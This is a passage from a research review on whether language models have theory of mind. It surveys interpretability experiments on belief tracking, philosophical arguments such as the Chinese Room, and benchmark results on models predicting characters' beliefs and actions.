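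If the copied activations contain the word "tea", the model should now answer "tea", as it did when the researchers copied them after layer 56. If they contain only the mark "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in its own story and answer "beer", as it did when the researchers copied them between layers 34 and 52. "Beer" is the wrong answer to the question in either story, so the second result is hard to explain unless the model uses something like the proposed mark.

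### When one character sees the other act

When the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown", because Bob did not fill the cup and the prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. If the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the right answer becomes "coffee".

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model creates another mark at the sentence about who can see whom and copies it to the tokens of the question. It later matches the two copies and retrieves information about Carla, which it uses to answer the question about Bob. They call this the visibility lookback.

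To test this, Prakash and colleagues took a story in which one character could not see the other and copied in activations from a version in which the character could. Copying the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying those at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. From layer 24 to layer 31, the answer changed only when both sets were copied together. This would be expected if the model has to match two copies of a mark during those layers, since changing only one copy would create a mismatch. Prakash and colleagues think the model retrieves Carla's ordering ID, but two-character stories can't settle this.

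These experiments show general tracking of who did what and who could see whom. The results could not come from a learned link between "thinks" and the original location. They also could not come from the loose association between ignorance and that location that Rivière and colleagues found in OLMo 2 13B, because the mechanism in these experiments connects each piece of information to a particular person. But the model seems to store what Bob did and turn it into an answer about what Bob believes only when asked. The prompt also states that a belief forms only when characters act or observe an action, so the model may partly be following that rule.

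No character in these restaurant stories has a false belief. Bob either knows what is in a container or has no idea, and each container is filled only once. A Sally-Anne story would link Sally and the marble to the basket, and Anne and the marble to the box, so the same lookbacks could find the basket for Sally. If Sally watched the move, though, the model would have two locations for her belief and would need to prefer the later one, which the restaurant stories don't test.

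Prakash and colleagues found some evidence that the mechanism extends to false beliefs. On BigToM's true- and false-belief stories, Llama-3-70B-Instruct also used ordering IDs and lookbacks, mostly in similar layers. However, it stored them in different parts of the activations, and the researchers could not run the full set of experiments on these stories. The mechanism also appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. None of the three models reliably solved three-character stories that mentioned who could see whom, so the researchers could confirm the mechanism with three characters only in stories without that information, and only in Qwen.

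The choice of models and stories also limits the conclusion. Prakash and colleagues picked models that scored above 80% on both kinds of story and analysed only questions those models answered correctly. OLMo 2 13B Instruct scored 52% without the visibility sentences and 36% with them. It might use a faulty version of the same mechanism or something quite different.

### Keeping a belief apart from reality

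A model reading a false-belief story has to keep the believed location separate from the real one. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied this separation with very short texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They tested versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

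Steele and colleagues searched for a small part of the model's activations that controls the answer when copied from one text to another. The part that controlled the answer about the believed colour also controlled the answer about the real colour, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect. They call this part a value slot, which holds a colour but does not determine whether that colour is Anna's belief or a fact.

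In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the value slot did not use this information to control the answer, so a probe's accuracy is not enough to show what the model uses to answer.

The choice between belief and reality happens at the end of the unfinished sentence. Steele and colleagues took a small part of the activations from a text about someone's belief about another object, which had a third colour, and copied it into a model that was about to give the real colour of the cup. In every case, the model switched to the colour Anna believed the cup to be. It did not name the third colour, as it would have if the copied part carried a colour. The researchers call this part a router, and found another that switches answers from belief to reality.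 Removing the belief router from OLMo 2 7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

Another experiment compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model has to infer. In one text, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Reversing whom Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. The part of the activations that controlled inferred beliefs largely worked on stated ones too, and vice versa. In the base models, each part had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on the other kind of belief. The model therefore does not depend on a representation that records only what someone saw.

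The router is the closest any of these studies comes to a belief variable, because it selects what a character believes over what is true. It also worked when the researchers replaced "believes" with "reckons" or "is convinced", so it does not depend on one verb. But it may not be specific to beliefs. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), that models use the same slot and a shared router for counterfactual, fictional and temporal statements. A model may handle "Anna believes the cup is blue" much as it handles "in the film, the cup is blue".

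Sahin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by another method. They found attention heads in the middle layers that register a mismatch between a representation and the world, and a separate group in later layers that retrieves the answer. Some of their comparison tasks use no natural language.

The texts that Steele and colleagues used are much simpler than a Sally-Anne story. Nothing moves, nobody looks for anything, and most of the answers are colours, though the value-slot result also held for materials. They describe their experiments as controlled tests of a mechanism, not a broad measure of ability. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) applies similar methods to newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, and to beliefs about beliefs. It separates questions that a model could get right by answering a simpler question, such as where the object really is, from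 questions that it could not get right that way. Studies of first-order beliefs need the same precaution.

### A small set of sensitive parameters

Another approach is to damage a model and see what it can no longer do. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, estimated which parameters most affected a model's predictions on false-belief stories and their controls. They excluded those that also mattered most for ordinary text and replaced the remaining ones, at most 0.005% of the parameters in each part of the model, with an average value. Llama 3 8B's average score on Kosinski's stories, including the true-belief controls, fell from 62% to 49%. Changing randomly chosen parameters had no such effect.

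The results don't support Kouwenhoven and colleagues' description of this work as having isolated parts of models that seem specialised for false-belief reasoning. The same changes made models worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most of them also did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way most of these models represent word order, which any story task depends on. They found no comparable set of parameters in Jamba, which represents word order differently, and its average score rose from 62% to 63%.

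The effects on individual stories also vary too much to be those of a "theory of mind" component. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on false-belief stories about misleading containers dropped from 66% to 32%, but its instruction-tuned version's accuracy rose from 88% to 96%. That version lost accuracy mainly on the controls, such as stories in which the character looks inside the container. The average drop is also somewhat exaggerated, because Wu and colleagues tried many settings for each model and reported the one that lowered its score most.

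The study shows that false-belief performance depends on a few parameters involved in reading text in order. It does not identify a belief variable, or even a mechanism for tracking who saw what.

### Adding and subtracting "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues used an intervention to test whether the final sentence causes the crossover they had found in models' answers. They chose OLMo 2 7B Instruct because its accuracy differed sharply between the endings "Sean thinks the book is in the" and "Sean goes to get the book from the".

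Each of the 12 scenarios has eight pairs of passages that differ only in this final sentence. For each pair, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token and subtracted those for the action sentence from those for the sentence with "thinks". They used these differences to build what they call a *think* vector, and then added it to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model read a test passage. To keep details of the test scenario out of the vector, they built a new one for each scenario from the other 11. They tried layers 8 to 16, and the effects were strongest at layers 10 to 12:

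| Character's belief | Final sentence | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "goes to get" | accuracy rises | accuracy falls |
| False | "thinks" | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| True | "goes to get" | accuracy falls | accuracy rises |
| True | "thinks" | little effect | accuracy rises |

Most of the results in the table could be explained if adding the vector pushes the model towards the Start location, which is right only for false beliefs, and subtracting it pushes the model away. The clear exception is the drop when the researchers added the vector to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks". They suggest that the extra push was redundant and disrupted the model. Testing a random vector of the same size, like the random direction that Zhu and colleagues tried, would show how much any change of that size disrupts the model.

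The vector acts more like a word association than a belief variable. Adding it lowered accuracy on true-belief passages with an action sentence. If the vector only made the model answer according to Sean's belief instead of the facts, as the router does, accuracy should not have fallen, because Sean's belief matches the facts in these passages. The vector therefore seems to push the model away from the object's real location, even when Sean knows where the object is.

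Leaving out the test scenario when building the vector shows that the effect carries over to new objects, names and places, but every scenario still has the same plot. The experiment also doesn't fully support the name "*think* vector". The two final sentences differ in their endings ("in the" and "from the") as well as their verbs, and the vector includes any effect of that difference. Building it from other pairs of verbs, such as "believes" and "looks for", would help separate these effects. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also suggest asking factual questions about the story while applying the vector. If the model then gave the wrong location for the object, the vector would be affecting more than the model's answers about what Sean thinks.

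## Arguments over what a pass shows

Knowing which parts of a model produce an answer does not settle whether the answer shows theory of mind. In early 2023, after GPT-3.5 had solved most of his false-belief tasks, Kosinski proposed two explanations. Language models might have developed theory of mind as a by-product of learning language, or they might have found patterns in language, unknown to the psychologists who wrote the tasks, that give the right answers without it. If the second explanation is right, he warned, decades of research would need re-examining, because people might be passing the tasks in the same way.

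In a later version of his paper, he more cautiously suggests that models may have answered some questions from memory or by using language patterns, and others by tracking what the characters believe. He leaves readers to decide whether that amounts to theory of mind.

Ullman replied that Kosinski's dilemma did not arise yet, because a model that fails on slightly altered stories has not really passed. This reply is weaker now that reasoning models get full marks on the standard stories and solve most of the altered ones. But Ullman expected later models to improve, and he argued that even then there would be options besides Kosinski's two.

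### Judging by behaviour

Someone who accepts that models have theory of mind can argue that they should be judged by the same standard as infants and apes. Psychologists have credited infants and apes with tracking beliefs because of where they looked, without knowing what went on in their heads. Naming the right location in story after story seems to be at least as strong evidence. Trott and colleagues call this the duck test, after the saying that whatever looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. On this view the ability comes in degrees, and a model that scores below people has a less developed form of it. Kosinski adds Alan Turing's point that people politely assume that others think, rather than asking them for proof.

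This view can be tested against behaviour. If a model passes the Sally-Anne test but fails whenever a belief is formed in some other way, then by the same standard its ability is narrow or absent. Kosinski objects that failures can't prove a model lacks theory of mind, just as a flock of white swans doesn't prove there are no black ones. That is true, but almost no result could then count against the claim that the model has theory of mind, unless its defender states in advance which failures would.

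A critic can also be consistent by doubting the evidence about infants, apes and models alike. Many of the infant findings have proved hard to reproduce, and sceptics never accepted the ape results as proof.

### Ruling models out in advance

Others think that a language model is not the kind of thing that can attribute beliefs to anyone. It has no body, senses or goals of its own, they argue, and no life among other people that would connect words such as "basket" and "believes" to anything outside the text. If a model passes, they conclude, the test must be flawed. Trott and colleagues call this axiomatic rejection and compare it to a proof by absurdity, which researchers have also used to expose flaws in brain imaging and surveys. Bloom and German criticised the false-belief task long before language models could attempt it, so blaming the test is not just a way to avoid an unwelcome result.

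The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument of this kind, the Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. The replies could pass for a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that a computer running a program doesn't understand language either.

Kosinski accepts that nobody in the Chinese room understands Chinese, but he thinks the room resembles a single neuron more than a whole network. He imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose operator does exactly what the neuron did. The operators understand nothing, yet he would credit the complete replica with theory of mind. On his view, theory of mind must therefore appear somewhere between one such neuron and the whole brain. If he is right, being made of mindless parts doesn't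 rule out theory of mind in a model. But the argument gives no reason to think that current models have reached that point, and Kosinski doesn't claim that it does.

Trott and colleagues point out that no test score could count against axiomatic rejection. Its defenders could change their minds only if the system changed, for instance by gaining a body and a social life, or if someone persuaded them that theory of mind does not require these things.

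### A test that is valid only for people

Ullman rejects both of Kosinski's options. Kosinski treats validity as a fixed property of the test, but a test can be valid for one group and not another. A spelling test measures what pupils have learned only if they can't use a dictionary. Children taking the Sally-Anne test have heard a tiny fraction of the language a model has read, and their minds are probably organised differently. A pass can therefore be good evidence that a child tracks mental states but poor evidence that a model does.

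Ullman also argues that people judge minds by the process behind the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but not a recording of the same words set off by a detector. Because people readily see minds where there are none, even in the wind, he thinks researchers should start from a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind.

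Trott and colleagues call this position differential construct validity. They describe it as trusting the test for people while denying in advance that models could attribute beliefs. Ullman's view is less strict. He thinks a machine could in principle have any human mental ability, so evidence about how models reach their answers could change his mind. If models and people reached their answers in the same way, the test would measure the same thing in both. Researchers would then have to decide whether to call that process belief attribution or something more general.

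It is harder to say how similar the processes must be. A loose standard would include almost any system that behaves correctly, while a strict one would exclude a mind merely because its parts are unfamiliar. The lookbacks in Llama-3-70B-Instruct have no obvious counterpart in neurons. But described more generally, the model stores who did what and works out the belief when asked, and people might do the same.

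Ullman's argument resolves the dilemma, but it does not show how models work. It also depends on the test being valid for people, which is somewhat doubtful because false-belief scores are only weakly linked to other measures of social understanding.

### Responding to cues or attributing mental states

Researchers who study animals have argued over a similar problem for decades. An animal that leaves food alone when a rival can see it might be attributing sight to the rival, or it might have learned that others approach food when their eyes are open and their bodies face it. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* calls animals that rely on such rules "behaviour readers". The two explanations usually predict the same behaviour, so passing a test doesn't show which is correct.

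*On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* points out that this argument applies to infants as much as to apes and dogs, and even to adults whenever they do not put their reasoning about minds into words. Since the argument casts doubt on so much human mindreading, it can't be a special reason to doubt models.

Language models can put reasoning about mental states into words. When Kosinski asked GPT-4 only what Sam would see in the mislabelled popcorn bag, it added that Sam was surprised that the contents didn't match the label. But models learned to talk about minds from people's writing, so such remarks are weaker evidence of mental-state tracking than an adult's explanation would be.

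Animal researchers have tried to avoid the problem by letting an animal find out for itself whether it can see through an unfamiliar barrier. The animal has not watched others behave around the barrier, so it has no rule to apply and must generalise from its own experience. Dogs failed a test of this kind. A language model has no experience of seeing, so the test has no direct equivalent in text.

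A positive result can leave open which mental state an animal attributes to others. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, defend an experiment in which bonobos pointed to hidden food more often, and faster, when their human partner did not know where it was. Their critics argue that the result is consistent with apes representing ignorance, but also with apes representing only states like knowledge. *The Social Brain Is Not Enough* recounts that Premack, ten years after asking whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, concluded that they attribute perceptions and wants to others but not beliefs.

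Halina proposes varying the cues, from closed eyes to an opaque barrier, until no short list of rules covers them. For a language model, the cues would be the many ways a character in a story can learn something, such as by watching, overhearing, reading a note or being told. Trott and colleagues would accept that a model attributes beliefs if it passed a wide range of such tests, provided they would accept the same evidence for people.

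The altered stories are a partial test of this kind. GPT-4 mostly answered correctly when someone told the character about the move, but it always failed when the containers were transparent, so it did not treat being told and seeing as two ways of gaining the same knowledge. Success would also be weaker evidence of mental-state tracking in a model than in an ape, because people have written about all these cues and what they imply, and a model could learn each connection separately from that text.

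### Associations learned from text

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) apply lessons from animal research to Kosinski's results in a letter replying to him, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They begin with Morgan's Canon, an old rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability when a lower one would do. They admit that the rule may lack a justification, but think it is also a mistake to overlook associative learning, which even simple electronic circuits can do.

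One explanation is that the people who wrote the training text, and those who rated the model's answers, all have a theory of mind, so their reasoning leaves regular patterns in what they write and prefer. On this view, a model can pass a false-belief task by reproducing these patterns, without attributing mental states to anyone.

Because scores rose so suddenly, Pang and colleagues also suspect that developers trained newer models to solve such tasks. They expect a model trained this way to attribute false beliefs to characters whenever a story resembles the familiar task, even if the container is transparent. GPT-4 had already made this error in tests by Shapira and colleagues, but the error could have other causes. A model could learn it from Sally-Anne stories in ordinary text, and Pi and colleagues traced much of the failure to models not inferring that a character who sees something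 knows about it. The sudden rise is also weak evidence of such training, since newer models improved at most things.

To test their explanation, they propose tasks with radically different patterns, not just new names and objects. They also suggest checking whether older models improve greatly without any tuning of the model itself, which would suggest to them that patterns in the data account for success. This second test is less convincing, because better prompting might instead bring out an ability the models already had. Pang and colleagues think it premature to credit models with theory of mind until researchers have excluded simpler explanations and several kinds of evidence agree, but they do not conclude that models lack it.

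"Association" covers processes too different to be a single explanation. The link between "thinks" and the original location is a simple association, and there is good evidence for it. Llama-3-70B-Instruct also learned from text how to connect each drink with the character who poured it and retrieve it on request, but that process is more complicated than linking two words.

### Whether a next-word predictor can represent beliefs

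A blunter objection is that a language model only predicts the next word and so can't represent beliefs at all. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) reply that a simple training objective can produce a complex system. By the objection's reasoning, they joke, people would be "just next-child producers", since evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants.

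They also argue that prediction might lead to human-like representations because people had aims when they wrote the training text, and a model that captures those aims should predict the text better. The same applies to characters' beliefs, because tracking where Sean thinks his book is helps predict where he will go. But in simple stories, the rule about who watched the move helps just as much, so training would reward using it too. The argument therefore shows only that prediction training *could* produce a representation of beliefs.

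Hussain and colleagues add that most current models are not trained on prediction alone, although prediction still takes up most of the data and computing power. They answer the related complaint that a model is "just a machine" by arguing that science often extends a concept beyond its first use, as when researchers began to attribute emotions to animals. They accept that people tend to see minds in simple machines, but point to an opposite tendency to regard human thought as too special to exist elsewhere. This second bias weakens Ullman's case for starting from a sceptical presumption, because Ullman mentions only the first.

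The rebuttal is about cognition in general, not beliefs, and it doesn't argue that models have cognition. It also deliberately leaves aside substantive arguments such as Searle's. It therefore defeats the claim that next-word prediction *obviously* rules out representing beliefs, but a careful defender of axiomatic rejection can accept the whole rebuttal without giving up that position.

### Matching answers and matching computations

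Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Suppose a person and a model both learn of an action A and infer the mental state behind it:

person: M = f(A)

model: M′ = f′(A)

M and M′ are the mental states that the person and the language model infer, and f and f′ are the computations they use to infer them. Whether the language model gives the same answers as the person (M′ = M) is a separate question from whether it arrives at them in the same way (f′ = f). A stricter claim is that the shared computation is like a theory, in that it contains a model of how mental states cause actions and runs that model backwards to infer mental states from an action.

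Most studies that credit language models with theory of mind compare the models' answers with people's, while most that deny it use altered stories to argue that models compute their answers differently. Hu and colleagues point out that both can be right. They prefer to ask about the computation, but psychologists disagree about what people compute. People might apply a theory of how minds work, imagine what they would do themselves, or recognise mental states directly from visible features.

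Tests can also mislead about either question. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may answer "kitchen" only because forks are usually there. The developer of a closed model may also train it on questions it has failed, so that it passes them next time without working any differently. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing open models with fixed parameters.

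Failures can be equally misleading. In one altered story by Shapira and colleagues, a hard drive's label "confusingly" gives the wrong contents, but the main character's boss then tells her what is on the drive. The word "confusingly" still suggests that someone will be confused. A model that follows this cue will answer incorrectly for a reason that has little to do with theory of mind.

### Whether attributed beliefs guide predicted actions

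Researchers can learn something about how a model reaches its answers, without looking inside it, by checking whether those answers are consistent. If a model works out what a character knows and uses this to predict her actions, it should rarely be right about what she knows but wrong about what she will do.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories don't use words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that Mary can't see into the can. Four of the tested models, including GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet, wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and the researchers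 kept only those that all three trained annotators judged valid.

The table shows results for seven of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50% on each question:

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
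| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o nearly always answered that Mary was unaware of the mould, but half the time it predicted that she would act as if she knew. Gu and colleagues conclude that models can infer mental states but often fail to apply them. They report that people answer more consistently across the three questions.

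The awareness scores probably overstate what some models understand. The character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" would get full marks. Llama-3.2-1B scored far higher than the larger Llama-3.2-3B, which got 62.1%. A bias towards "no" is a likelier explanation for this than better understanding. True-belief controls would reveal such a bias.

The judgement question has the same weakness, since "reasonable" is always the right answer. It is also ambiguous, because someone might call buying mouldy crisps unreasonable and mean only that it turned out badly. The question about what Mary will do is clearer, though a reader may expect mould to matter in a story that mentions it.

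Reminding the models of their own answers about awareness raised GPT-4o's accuracy on actions from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. On judgements, Claude rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on actions only to 62.8%. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning covered the danger but not whether the neighbour knew about the snake, and it predicted that the neighbour would call animal control. These models can often use a fact about someone's knowledge when reminded of it, but do not reliably do so without a reminder.

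### One theory for two situations

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that any theory of mind must explain how mental states cause behaviour, though a model need not reason like a person. They say the theory should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically (coherence), apply equally to different situations (abstractness), and give predictions that agree with its explanations (consistency).

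To test coherence, the researchers described a man called Jason standing next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the real contents, what Jason believes they are, and which fruit he likes. GPT-4o predicts which container he will open. The researchers tried all 243 combinations and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket". In eight ninths of the combinations, Jason is wrong about at least one container.

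GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a set of rules for human reasoning that took account of Jason's beliefs, his desires and the distance, and less well with versions that left out any of these. The task is easy, because the rules predict "box" 85% of the time. Jason has reason to cross the room to the basket only if he thinks it has fruit he likes and the box does not. But a rule of always choosing the box matched GPT-4o's answers less well than the full rules did, so the model was using some of the other information.

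The prompt states what Jason believes, but GPT-4o has to infer what Mary knows, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with its poor predictions about Mary. Its improvement after a reminder also suggests that it uses stated beliefs more reliably than ones it has to infer.

To test abstractness, Muchovej and colleagues turned the same problem into a choice between two films at a foreign festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Action and romance replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. Every combination in one setting has a counterpart in the other, so they expected GPT-4o's answers in the two settings to correlate almost perfectly. They also had it work backwards from actions to beliefs and desires:

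| What GPT-4o estimated | Correlation between settings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The beliefs that GPT-4o inferred carried over fairly well between the two settings, but the desires hardly did. The low correlation for actions is harder to interpret. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a much greater burden than walking 50 steps, so someone with a single theory of mind might reasonably choose differently in the two settings. Muchovej and colleagues deliberately avoided a human benchmark, so their study doesn't show how closely people's answers would correlate.

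The consistency test compared GPT-4o's explanations with its predictions. Suppose GPT-4o is told that Jason, who likes only apples, walked to the basket, and it infers that he thought the box contained apples. Given that belief, it should predict that he would open the box, which contradicts what he did. A consistent theory would never produce such a contradiction, but GPT-4o fell short of a perfect score in both settings. It also failed a stricter test, which used Bayes' rule to calculate the beliefs and desires its predictions implied and compared them with those it inferred.

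Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and explanations are unrelated. That doesn't follow from an imperfect score, though the score is evidence against GPT-4o using a single consistent theory for both. They tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o that answered without reasoning first. They expect other models to do similarly, but the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 were much better than GPT-4o at predicting and judging what Mary would do, so those models might do better here too.
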